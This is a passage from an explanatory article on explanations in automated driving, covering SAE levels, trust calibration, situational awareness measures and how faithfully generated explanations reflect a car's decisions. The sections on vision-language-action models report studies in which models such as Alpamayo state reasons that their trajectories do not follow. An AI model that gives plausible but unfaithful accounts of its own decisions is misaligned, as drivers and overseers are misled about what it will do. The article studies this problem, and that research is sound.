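# Explanations in automated driving and their effects on trust and situational awareness

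## Drivers, passengers, trust and situational awareness

Automated vehicles perform some or all of the driving themselves. Explanations in automated driving are messages and displays that inform the people inside the vehicle about what it has detected, what it predicts other road users will do, what it will do next and why, or how sure it is. Examples include a spoken phrase such as "obstacle ahead" and a coloured outline overlaid on a pedestrian seen through the windshield.

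Researchers hope that explanations will help people trust automated cars and keep track of the surrounding traffic. Whether this is good depends on the car and the person's role in it. More trust helps only if the car deserves it. Someone who knows what is happening on the road may have a duty to act, or may have no means of doing so. An explanation can raise trust without matching it better to the car's abilities, and it can do either without improving awareness of the traffic.

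### What the human has to do

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard usually used to describe the human's job, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. Explanations become more important from Level 2 upwards.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the car without waiting for a prompt. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a public guide from the US road safety regulator, summarises the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor."

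At Level 3, the car does all of the driving under limited conditions, such as slow stop-and-go traffic on a freeway. The driver does not have to supervise it but has to stay ready for a takeover request, a signal from the car to resume control. SAE also expects the driver to notice obvious faults that might not trigger a request, such as a broken suspension part.

At Level 4, the car handles emergencies itself, still only under limited conditions, and everyone inside is a passenger. Suppose a Level 4 feature drives only on motorways and the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway ends. The car may sound an alert, but if nobody responds, it must reach a safe state, typically by stopping. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive.

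In the standard, a level applies to the feature that is switched on at the moment, so one person can be both a driver and a passenger within a single trip. SAE International excludes systems that inform or warn the driver about hazards from the levels because they do not change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, explanations do not change a car's level, and the driver of a Level 2 car still has to supervise it, however good its display is.

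Awareness of traffic matters for safety at Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver who has not noticed a cyclist cannot step in if the car fails to detect the cyclist too. A Level 3 user may be reading when a takeover request comes, and then has little time to work out what is happening on the road. At Level 4, a passenger who misses the same cyclist should not endanger anyone, because the car is designed to drive without the passenger's help. Awareness at this level mainly supports comfort and trust. For example, hard braking is probably less alarming to a passenger who can see the reason for it.

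Findings about passengers therefore do not necessarily apply to drivers. A display that reassures people might be an improvement in a robotaxi but do harm in a Level 2 vehicle if reassured drivers look away from the road.

### Inside the driving system

Many explanations are based on the steps the car takes to reach a decision. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, describe how these steps commonly work. The car builds a model of its surroundings from cameras, radars, lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), maps and GPS. It first detects the objects in the scene, then predicts what they will most likely do, and then plans its own manoeuvre. A component called the driving policy turns the model into steering, braking and acceleration.

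Detection can supply a display with outlines around pedestrians and vehicles, prediction can add a symbol for someone who seems about to cross, and planning can add the planned path. Each step can go wrong separately. A car may detect a pedestrian correctly, wrongly predict that the person will wait, and plan a path that would be sensible if the prediction were right. The outline around the pedestrian would be accurate, but a driver who took it as a sign that the car was responding correctly would be mistaken.

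Other systems use a single neural network that has learned from examples to turn camera images into driving actions. Such a network may not contain an explicit list of pedestrians or a separate forecast of their movements that a designer could copy onto a screen. The designer then has to train the network to produce these as additional outputs, or use another model to describe the network's behaviour. With either method, the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the car's decision.

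### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or an automated system, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter for driving because a passenger cannot be certain what the car will do and could be hurt if it does the wrong thing.

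Reliance is what a person does with the automation, such as leaving it engaged or looking away from the road. Lee and See describe a sequence from beliefs about the automation, to the attitude of trust, to an intention to use it, and finally to reliance. One step does not always lead to the next. A driver may trust the automation and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and drivers' confidence in their own driving also affect whether they use it.

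Drivers can trust an automated car more than its capability warrants, which is overtrust, or less, which is distrust. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate distrust with paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Kraus (2019) points out in *The more you know* that a distrustful driver would keep driving by hand even where the automation could drive more safely.

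Between these lies appropriate trust, or calibrated trust, which matches what the car can do in the situation at hand. The last part of that definition is the demanding one, and Lee and See break it down further:

- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability.
- Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the car can do produces only a small change in trust.
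- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust the car to hold its lane on a dry motorway but not to spot a pedestrian in heavy rain.

A person can trust a car roughly the right amount overall and still trust it at the wrong moments. General information about the car, such as its safety record, can correct the overall level of trust. To adjust their trust as the situation changes, people need information about that situation, which is the strongest reason for displaying explanations during the drive.

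Lee and See's model also suggests how explanations could affect trust. In the model, people base their beliefs about automation on how well it performs, how it operates (its process), and what it was designed to do (its purpose). Those beliefs shape trust, trust influences reliance, and relying on the automation gives people new experience of it, which changes their beliefs again. Explanations mostly add information about process. This can make trust less dependent on the last few minutes of smooth driving, provided that people infer the process correctly. Trust ought to fall if an explanation reveals that the car has failed to detect a cyclist, and nothing in the model implies that more information should always increase trust.

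### Situational awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, set out the standard definition of situational awareness in a 1995 paper that IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls a landmark. The definition has three levels (unrelated to the SAE levels): perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

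For example, a pedestrian walks around the front of a stopped bus and disappears behind it. A driver who has seen the bus and the pedestrian has perceived the elements. Understanding means grasping that the pedestrian is probably crossing the road and that the bus blocks each one's view of the other. Projection means expecting the pedestrian to step into the lane in a second or two, so that the car needs to slow down now. A driver who clearly sees the bus but is startled when the person comes out from behind it has reached only the first level.

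An explanation could help at any of the three by marking the pedestrian, indicating that the pedestrian intends to cross, or announcing that the car is about to brake. But the bus may also hide the pedestrian from the car's sensors. If the display then shows no outline behind the bus, it means that the car has detected nobody there, but a hurried viewer could easily take it to mean that nobody is there.

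Automation can weaken awareness by taking away the tasks that used to maintain it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) found little agreement on what the term meant and proposed definitions based on physical control of the car and monitoring of the situation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) summarises these definitions: a driver who both controls the car and monitors the driving is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop. Level 2 requires the driver to stay at least on the loop, while Level 3 allows the driver to leave it but requires them to return on request.

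*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compared how people perceive hazards when they drive by hand and when they are on the loop, supervising the automation. The study put 48 regular drivers in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person made four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, one by hand and one with hands-off Level 2 automation by day, and the same two after dark. The researchers told the drivers that the automation could not detect or respond to hazards, and that they had to watch the road and take over to avoid a collision. In each drive, three hazards developed fully, such as a pedestrian who crossed from the left, and three similar ones did not. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at each hazard.

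For the hazards that developed, drivers looked about equally early in both modes. They acted later under automation:

| Hazard | First braking or steering, manual | First braking or steering, hands-off Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the event began | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

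The difference is 0.97 seconds for the pedestrian from the left, and a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres in that time. Under automation, the drivers were also less likely to react at all to pedestrians who walked up to the road and stopped.

Lee and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Drivers may have expected the car to respond, despite what the researchers had told them, or they may have needed extra time to get their hands back on the wheel. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. It also did not test explanations, because the dashboard showed only the speed and the state of the automation. The researchers inferred perception from gaze and did not test awareness or ask drivers to rate it. Hazards occurred about once a minute, which may have kept people more alert than a long uneventful trip would. In an earlier 40-minute experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, which the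 Leeds team cites, the ability to tell hazardous events from harmless ones declined more steeply over time under Level 2 than in manual driving.

Even so, these drivers had already looked at the hazard, so a display that only drew their attention to it sooner might not have helped. They may have needed to know that the car was not going to brake.

### How researchers measure trust and awareness

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In a widely used one, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate twelve statements about an automated system, some expressing trust and others suspicion. It applies to any kind of automation, so it contains nothing specific to driving. A later questionnaire by Körber draws partly on Lee and See. According to Colley and colleagues, it covers how competent, reliable, understandable and predictable the system seems, and what people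 think of its developers' intentions. It also covers familiarity with similar systems and people's general tendency to trust automation, which helps researchers separate the effect of a display from differences between the people who saw it.

Both of these work best as judgments of a system as a whole. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD), which Holthausen and colleagues introduced in 2020, concerns a single situation, and researchers can give it again after every scene. People rate six statements, listed by Avetisyan and colleagues, on a seven-point scale:

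- whether they trusted the automation in this situation
- whether they would have performed better than the car
- whether the car performed well enough for them to do something else
- whether the situation was risky
- whether the car made a safe judgment
- whether it reacted appropriately to its surroundings

Repeated ratings of this kind can show whether trust drops when the car does badly, which a single rating at the end of a drive cannot. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, similarly criticize questionnaires given only after a study, because they can miss real-time changes in trust. Even the situational scale depends on what the person noticed, so someone may rate a near miss with a cyclist as a safe judgment by the car if they never saw the cyclist.

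The larger limitation is that a trust score alone cannot show whether that much trust is warranted, even if an explanation raises the average from 4 to 5 out of 7. People who are inclined to trust automation also do not necessarily monitor it carelessly. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

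Researchers can observe reliance directly by recording whether people switch the automation on, how soon they take over, or how long they look away from the road. These measures capture what matters for safety, but they are uncertain evidence of trust because people have other reasons for what they do. In the Leeds experiment, drivers had instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible, and it switched itself back on ten seconds after they disengaged it. Time spent in automated mode would therefore have been very weak evidence of their trust. Online studies cannot observe reliance directly, because people watching a video of a drive have no car to rely on and can only say what they would do.

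The more objective method for measuring awareness is the freeze-probe test SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), in which researchers stop the scenario and ask questions with right and wrong answers. Avetisyan and colleagues used it in an online study with 340 licensed US drivers, who watched simulated drives with one of several kinds of explanation or with none. In the training scene, the simulation froze and the drivers answered three multiple-choice questions, one for each of Endsley's levels: which road user was in front of the car (a pedestrian), what had called for attention (the pedestrian's intention to cross), and what would need attention if the scene resumed (the possibility that the car would hit the pedestrian). There were three questions in each of six scenes, so a perfect score was 18.

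A freeze-probe test can identify people who wrongly believe they know what is going on. However, it covers only what the researchers thought to ask, and the interruption may prompt people to watch more carefully for the next one. The test also can't be used in real traffic, which cannot be paused. A particular concern in studies of explanations is that people may read the right answer off the display without having understood the road. A correct answer also does not show that a driver would act in time, which was the weak point at Leeds.

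The alternative is self-rated awareness, most often with SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique). People judge how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they were able to supply, and how well they understood what was happening. The usual score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

SART is quick, does not interrupt the drive and can be used after a drive on a real road. However, people cannot report what they failed to notice. A driver who missed a pedestrian behind a bus may remember a calm street and rate their awareness highly. The formula also gives a higher score when a display makes a scene feel less demanding, even if the driver understands the scene no better. When a study reports that explanations improved awareness, it therefore matters whether the researchers tested awareness or asked people to rate it.

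### An invented example: more reliance or better reliance

The numbers in this example are invented. A car meets 100 situations, copes with 90 of them and fails in 10. In each one a person decides whether to rely on the car or to intervene. Discrimination is the difference between two probabilities:

discrimination = P(rely | car copes) − P(rely | car fails).

The score is 1 if a person relies on the car in every situation it handles and in no others, and 0 if their reliance is unrelated to whether the car handles the situation. Without any explanation, people rely on the car in 70% of the situations it handles and 70% of those it doesn't. Designers then try two explanations, A and B.

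| | Rely when the car copes (90 situations) | Rely when the car fails (10 situations) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% (63) | 70% (7) | 0 |
| Explanation A | 90% (81) | 90% (9) | 0 |
| Explanation B | 90% (81) | 30% (3) | 0.60 |

With either explanation, the number of situations in which people rely on the car when it can cope rises from 63 to 81. Explanation A makes people more willing to rely on the car whether or not it can cope, so the number of failures in which nobody intervenes also rises, from 7 to 9. Only explanation B makes reliance more appropriate, because it helps people tell when the car can cope and when it can't, and the number of failures in which nobody intervenes falls from 7 to 3.

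Some natural ways of scoring the result would not show this. With Explanation A, people rely on the car in 90% of situations and the car copes in 90% of situations, so on average their reliance looks perfectly calibrated. Counting correct decisions also makes A look better than it is. People decide correctly in 66 of the 100 situations without an explanation (63 by relying and 3 by intervening) and in 82 with A, simply because the car usually copes, so relying on it is usually right. With B they decide correctly in 88, which makes B look only slightly better than A, although it leaves a third as many failures uncorrected.

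Discrimination is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. Taking over unnecessarily usually does little harm, while relying on a car that is failing can kill someone. To measure discrimination, an experiment must include situations in which the car fails, as some studies of wrong explanations do. If the car never fails, A and B produce the same result, a rise in reliance from 70% to 90%.

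## How explanations are generated and whether they match the car's decisions

An explanation must accurately describe what an automated car is doing if it is to help people tell when the car will cope. Its accuracy depends on how designers generate it. Some explanations come directly from the components that choose the manoeuvre, while others come from software trained to write about driving as people do. This software can produce an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, for example a sensible reason for braking that has nothing to do with why the car braked.

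Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist in its lane. Oncoming traffic prevents it from overtaking, a van further ahead is braking, and the car slows down. "Slowing down for the cyclist" is a plausible explanation, but it is unfaithful if the car was responding to the van's brake lights. A driver who believed it would expect the car to slow down for the next cyclist, even if no van was braking ahead.

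### Displaying the results of each step

In a modular system, which has separate components for detection, prediction and planning, the designer can show each component's output on a screen. In the cyclist scene, the detector outputs a box with a type, position and speed, the predictor outputs the cyclist's likely path, and the planner outputs a route on which the car slows down. The planner used that same box and predicted path, so the display faithfully shows the information the planner had.

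A display that outlines a cyclist, a van and three parked cars does not show which of them made the car brake. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) criticizes displays that show only what the car perceives and where it plans to go, because they leave "why", "why not" and "what if" questions unanswered. A designer can identify a cause by running the planner again without the cyclist and checking whether the car still brakes. This is fairly easy in a modular system, where the cyclist is one entry in a list of objects.

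### Attention maps and the masking test

A single network that turns camera images into driving actions may have no such list. Early researchers therefore tried to find out which parts of the image the network used. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny trained a network with a built-in attention layer to predict steering from camera images.

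An attention layer works on an image that earlier layers have divided into a grid of regions, each described by a list of numbers, x<sub>i</sub>. A small scoring network gives each region a score, e<sub>i</sub>, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

α<sub>i</sub> = exp(e<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(e<sub>j</sub>).

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. In the simplest version, the layer then adds up the regions in proportion to their weights,

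z = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>,

and the rest of the network computes steering or braking from z. To produce the explanation, the designer colours each region of the image by its weight. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use the same softmax calculation, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe, but they repeat it across many layers, so one map no longer covers everything the network does.

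The numbers below are invented and reduce the cyclist scene to four regions. With the full image, the network brakes at 3.0 m/s².

| Region | Score | Attention weight | Braking with the region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.4 m/s² |
| Van | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.9 m/s² |
| Parked car | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.0 m/s² |
| Sky | −1.0 | 0.03 | 3.0 m/s² |

The heatmap would show a bright patch on the cyclist. This alone doesn't prove that the cyclist caused the braking, because later layers may make little use of a region with a high weight. The last column comes from a masking test, which covers one region, runs the network again and measures the change in its output:

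effect of region i = |output for the full image − output with region i masked|.

Masking the cyclist changes the braking by 2.6 m/s², while masking anything else changes it by at most 0.1 m/s², so the map is right to highlight the cyclist. If masking the van had stopped the braking, the bright patch on the cyclist would have been misleading. Kim and Canny applied a similar test to steering and removed highlighted regions from the map if masking them made little difference.

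Masking can mislead because a grey patch in the road is unlike anything in ordinary driving footage, so the network may react to the patch itself. Masking can also miss a real cause when there are two. If the van's brake lights and the cyclist would each have been enough to make the car slow down, it will still slow down when only the cyclist is covered. A large effect shows only that the region mattered, not that the network distinguished a cyclist from a pedestrian.

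Saliency maps look similar to attention maps but don't need an attention layer. They estimate how sensitive a trained network's output is to each part of the image. Omeiza cites work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that such methods can produce spurious heatmaps, and doubts that either kind of map gives passengers or drivers a clear message. Both kinds are probably more useful to engineers looking for faults.

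### Reasons learned from human annotators

Sentences are easier to understand. In 2018, Kim, Canny and others released BDD-X, a dataset of driving videos with human-written descriptions of what the car did and why. In their system, a controller predicted the car's movements from the video, and a text generator used the video features and the controller's output to write a sentence one word at a time, such as "the car slows down because there is a cyclist ahead". They also trained the generator to attend to the same regions as the controller. This made the sentence more likely to mention something the controller had used, but did not guarantee it.

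Better software cannot remove one limitation of the training sentences, which is that annotators wrote them by watching recordings of human drivers and inferring their reasons. A network that reproduces these sentences well has learned what observers say about similar scenes. Its explanations may differ from the human driver's actual reasons and need not reflect what causes the network's own decisions.

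BDD-OIA, which followed in 2020, replaced sentences with a fixed list of four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 reasons. Researchers still use it. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier networks produced reasons without any information about the decision they were supposed to explain. Their network extracts features from a dashboard camera image and calculates a probability for each action. It then combines those probabilities with the features to calculate the reasons. For the cyclist, the correct output would be "stop" with "obstacle: rider".

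They also propose a stricter score, Joint F1, which requires the action and the reason to be correct together. It accepts 33 combinations, such as "stop" with "traffic light", but not "stop" with "road is clear".

This prevents some absurd explanations, but the order of the calculation limits what the reasons can show:

action = A(image), reasons = R(image, action).

The network calculates the reasons after the action, so the reasons cannot have influenced the action. They could still accurately describe what led to it, since both calculations share most of the network and may respond to the same object, such as a cyclist. Joint F1 cannot show whether they do, because it compares both the action and the reasons with human labels.

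### Trees and rules

Omeiza's own generators use decision trees. The input is a table of observations, such as which road users are nearby and what the traffic lights show, instead of raw images. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an action, so the answers along the way can serve as the explanation. A tree for the cyclist scene might ask:

1. Is there a road user ahead in this lane? Yes.
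2. Is that road user slower than the car? Yes.
3. Is there room to overtake? No.
4. Action: slow down.

A template turns the path into a sentence: "Slowing down because there is a slower cyclist ahead and no room to overtake." Changing the answer about room to overtake produces a counterfactual explanation: "If there were room, the car would overtake." Omeiza's algorithms generate both types of explanation.

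If a decision tree or a set of rules drives the car, its trace necessarily shows how the car reached its decision. Omeiza's trees instead produce explanations after the fact. In the case study on driving actions, the tree-based model predicted the vehicle's action correctly in 75% of test cases and did better on stopping and moving than on the other actions. In the other 25%, the tree's tests led to an action that the vehicle did not take. Even when the prediction is correct, the driver or driving policy may have used different criteria. The tree is easy to inspect, but it doesn't necessarily show what led to the vehicle's action.

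### Driving models that reason in words

Since about 2023, large models that combine language and vision have done much of this work. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, reports a shift from models that only describe or discuss a driving scene to vision-language-action models, which also output a trajectory (the car's planned path over the next few seconds). Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models from the chip maker NVIDIA, has become the usual test case because anyone can download and run the models.

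The first of these reasoning models, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), takes camera images and the car's recent motion as input. A language-and-vision model first generates a short text that names a driving decision and its causes. A second module, the action expert, then refines random numbers in several steps into a trajectory of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. In the cyclist scene, the text might be "Slow down for the cyclist ahead since oncoming traffic blocks the other lane", and the trajectory's points should then get closer together as the car slows.

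NVIDIA's researchers tried to avoid some faults of earlier training data. Its annotators had often seen what happened after the decision, so they cited causes that the driver could not have known about yet. For Alpamayo, annotators could name causes only from the two seconds before the decision, and they chose the decision from a fixed list. GPT-5 and similar models labelled most of the 700,000 video segments, and roughly a tenth had human-verified labels. The reasons were still an observer's explanation of what a human driver did.

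Reasoning in words appears to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, a version of the model that reasoned in words left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for one that output only trajectories. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. Practice at writing reasons might teach a model to interpret scenes better, even if some of those reasons don't accurately explain the decisions that follow.

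Text can influence the trajectory only if the model generates it first, and even then it may not. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's action expert draws on the stored state of the whole language-and-vision model, which covers the images and the car's motion as well as the text. The trajectory could therefore come almost entirely from the images. Other designs produce the text and the trajectory in parallel from the same visual features, partly because generating text takes time. On the hardware NVIDIA used, Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds per decision, including 70 for the text.

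### Similarity to human-written reasons

Researchers usually score a generated reason by comparing it with one written by a person. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on machine translation and summarisation, count shared words and phrases. They measure meaning only crudely, since "slowing for the cyclist ahead" and "slowing for the cyclist behind" differ by one word. A language model can judge better. When NVIDIA's researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision and its causes, it agreed with human graders 92% of the time.

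Even with a better judge, a similarity score would not test whether an explanation is faithful to the car's decision, because it depends only on the generated sentence and the human one. If one car brakes for the cyclist and another for the van, but both generate "slowing down for the cyclist", they get the same score.

Language-and-vision models can give plausible answers about driving scenes without seeing them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DriveBench and asked 12 models questions about driving scenes, first with the camera images and then with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby road users were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the camera images and 59.5% without them. People who could see the images scored 93.3%. The models could guess from the question's wording, which mentioned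 the camera and the object's position, and from general patterns in traffic. When another language model graded GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions, the answers given without images scored about 95% as high as those given with them.

The largest version of Qwen2-VL was an exception, falling from 60.0% to 23.5%. All of these models are now old, and the benchmark tested answers to questions, not trajectories. Its main lesson is that a good score for an explanation did not show that the model had used the picture.

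NVIDIA's own training results support this. The researchers trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 further, rewarding it for reasons that a larger model graded as similar to reference reasons. The explanations improved by this usual standard, with the average grade rising from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But they described what the car was about to do less accurately, as the score for consistency with the model's own trajectories fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

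### Whether the reason agrees with the trajectory

To calculate that consistency score, a program translated each trajectory into simple labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. A pair counted as consistent only if both speed and steering matched. When the researchers added this check to the training reward, consistency rose to 0.85. This shows that training can reduce contradictions, but the model was scored by the same rule it had trained on, so independent checks would be more informative.

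In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) manually examined 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories that Alpamayo 1.5, a later model, produced in simulations reconstructed from real drives. They first judged the reasons without looking at the trajectories and found 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 made at least one claim that the camera images did not support. One, for example, cited a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane.

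For the 100 reliable reasons, the researchers then checked whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre, and in 26 cases it did not. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74, so a mismatch may be a useful warning sign. Their automatic mismatch monitor caught most of the unsafe cases but also raised many false alarms.

The team selected scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. Two annotators practised together on 20 pairs, then one judged the reliability of the rest and the other checked only ten of those. Reliability varied a lot by manoeuvre, from 40 of 52 cases for reasons for following another vehicle to only 16 of 42 for reasons for changing lanes. Reasons for yielding, which matters most to cyclists and pedestrians, were reliable in three of eight cases, but eight is too few to conclude much.

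Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, limited to left and right, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes in which a model's stated reason committed it to one side and checked which side its trajectory ended on.

| Model | Scenes | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
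| AutoVLA, NVIDIA scenes | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had not received the extra training that rewarded consistency, but Alpamayo 1.5 did no better even after a further round of reinforcement learning.

The method may exaggerate the mismatch between the stated reasons and the car's path. Alpamayo's reasons often mention a slight nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend will still finish to the right of where it was initially pointing. Yu and colleagues found they had to compare trajectories with the lanes on a map for this reason. The results also don't cover braking. Still, a passenger told "nudging left" by one of these models would learn almost nothing about whether the car would end up to the left or right of where it was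 initially pointing.

### What a test of faithfulness needs

AutoVLA's 93% might look like evidence of faithfulness, but a model can choose its trajectory from the images and separately generate a sentence that fits. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. A test has to change something and observe what follows. For the sentence "slowing down for the cyclist", it would include at least these steps:

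1. Check that the trajectory slows down at all.
2. Remove the cyclist from the images as realistically as possible and run the model again. If the cyclist was the cause, the car should brake less and the sentence should no longer mention a cyclist.
3. Remove something irrelevant, such as a parked car, to make sure that editing the image does not change the trajectory by itself.
4. If the text comes before the trajectory, restore the original images and change the sentence, for example to "the road is clear". A trajectory that depends on the sentence should change.
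5. Reword the sentence without changing its meaning. The trajectory should stay about the same.

The second step is a more careful version of the masking test. Manalu and colleagues removed objects with an image-editing model that also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. The models' new reasons consistently left out the removed object, which is good evidence that the earlier mentions depended on the images. The new trajectories did not always match the new reasons, though the researchers don't report how often this happened.

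To test the sentences, they edited each model's own text while keeping the images the same, and measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories. They subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase:

effect of meaning = change after a false edit − change after a paraphrase.

Effects are given here as percentages of the change caused by blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, another driving model, false content had an average effect of only about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an effect of about 16%. These models needed some text in that position but made little use of what it said. So AutoVLA depended very little on the content of its reasons, although its trajectories nearly always went the way those reasons stated. False content had more influence on Alpamayo 1.5, between 14% and 19%, even though its statements about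 left and right were useless as predictions.

Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 have produced conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that inserting contradictory reasons, some calling for emergency braking and others for hard acceleration, had no measurable influence on the model's trajectory. Yu and colleagues cite another benchmark, VLADriveBench, which examined acceleration and braking in a driving simulator. Its developers concluded that the reasoning does shape the model's actions. Differences in the scenes, the wording of the edits and the measure of change could all contribute to the conflict, but nobody seems to have run the methods side by side. The evidence on ORION is more consistent, since VLADriveBench's developers also found that its reasoning had no effect on its actions.

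It is less clear how much the text should influence the car's actions. Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition requires the text to carry all the information that determines the action, so the images can affect the trajectory only through the text. If someone changed the text to "the road is clear", a model that met this definition would drive at a cyclist its cameras could plainly see. A third of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons in Yu and colleagues' sample were unreliable, so a car that can act against its text is probably safer. For explanations, it seems more sensible to require only that the cause named in the text affected the manoeuvre. Removing the cyclist to see if the manoeuvre changes tests this directly, whether the text comes before or after the decision.

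### When a correct account of the scene is enough

A driver supervising a Level 2 car may not care how an explanation was generated. They need to know that there is a cyclist ahead, and a correct message is useful whichever software produced it. A separate detector might be more useful than a faithful report of the driving policy's reasoning, because it could notice a cyclist the policy had missed. Omeiza draws a related distinction between accident investigators, who need comprehensive and faithful accounts, and passengers, who need explanations they can understand.

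This reply holds when people use the explanation to learn about the road, but not when they use it to decide whether to intervene. The drivers in the Leeds experiment had usually seen the hazard and still acted late under automation, possibly because they expected the car to respond. A message such as "Cyclist ahead" from a separate detector could strengthen that expectation even when the planned trajectory doesn't include braking. Drivers who are deciding whether to intervene therefore also need a correct description of the planned manoeuvre. The car can provide one without explaining its network, by displaying the trajectory or by checking the message against the trajectory before announcing it.

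The actual cause matters when people use explanations to predict what the car will do in future situations. A driver who hears "slowing down for the cyclist" on ten trips will reasonably conclude that the car slows down for cyclists. If the car was following a van each time, every message described the scene and the manoeuvre correctly, but the driver will still be wrong about what happens when a cyclist is alone on the road. Developers deciding whether a fault needs fixing and investigators working after a crash can be misled in the same way. A Level 4 passenger cannot intervene, so the mistake is less immediately dangerous, but it could still affect whether that person rides in the car again.

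## Showing what the car detects, predicts and plans

An automated car can also show, without words, what it detects, predicts and plans. Designers of these displays want to make it easier for people to keep track of the traffic. Many also want people to see when the software misses something, so that they trust the car only as much as its performance justifies. Experiments provide some evidence that such displays improve situational awareness, but very little evidence that people correct their trust when they can see the software's mistakes.

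### From camera images to overlays and arrows

Coloured overlays usually start with semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". The display then tints each pixel according to its class. Semantic segmentation alone would merge two people standing close together into one patch. Instance segmentation separates individual objects, and panoptic segmentation combines the two methods.

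Developers usually score these networks by intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

IoU = pixels that both the network and a human annotator assigned to the class ÷ pixels that either of them assigned to it.

Suppose pedestrians cover 10,000 pixels in a set of test images. If the network finds 9,000 of those pixels and wrongly labels 1,000 others as pedestrians, its score is 9,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 82%. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) used a network that averaged over 80% on city scenes, a record in 2020. But you cannot tell from the score what a passenger would see. The 1,000 missing pixels could be ragged edges around every pedestrian or one distant pedestrian missed completely.

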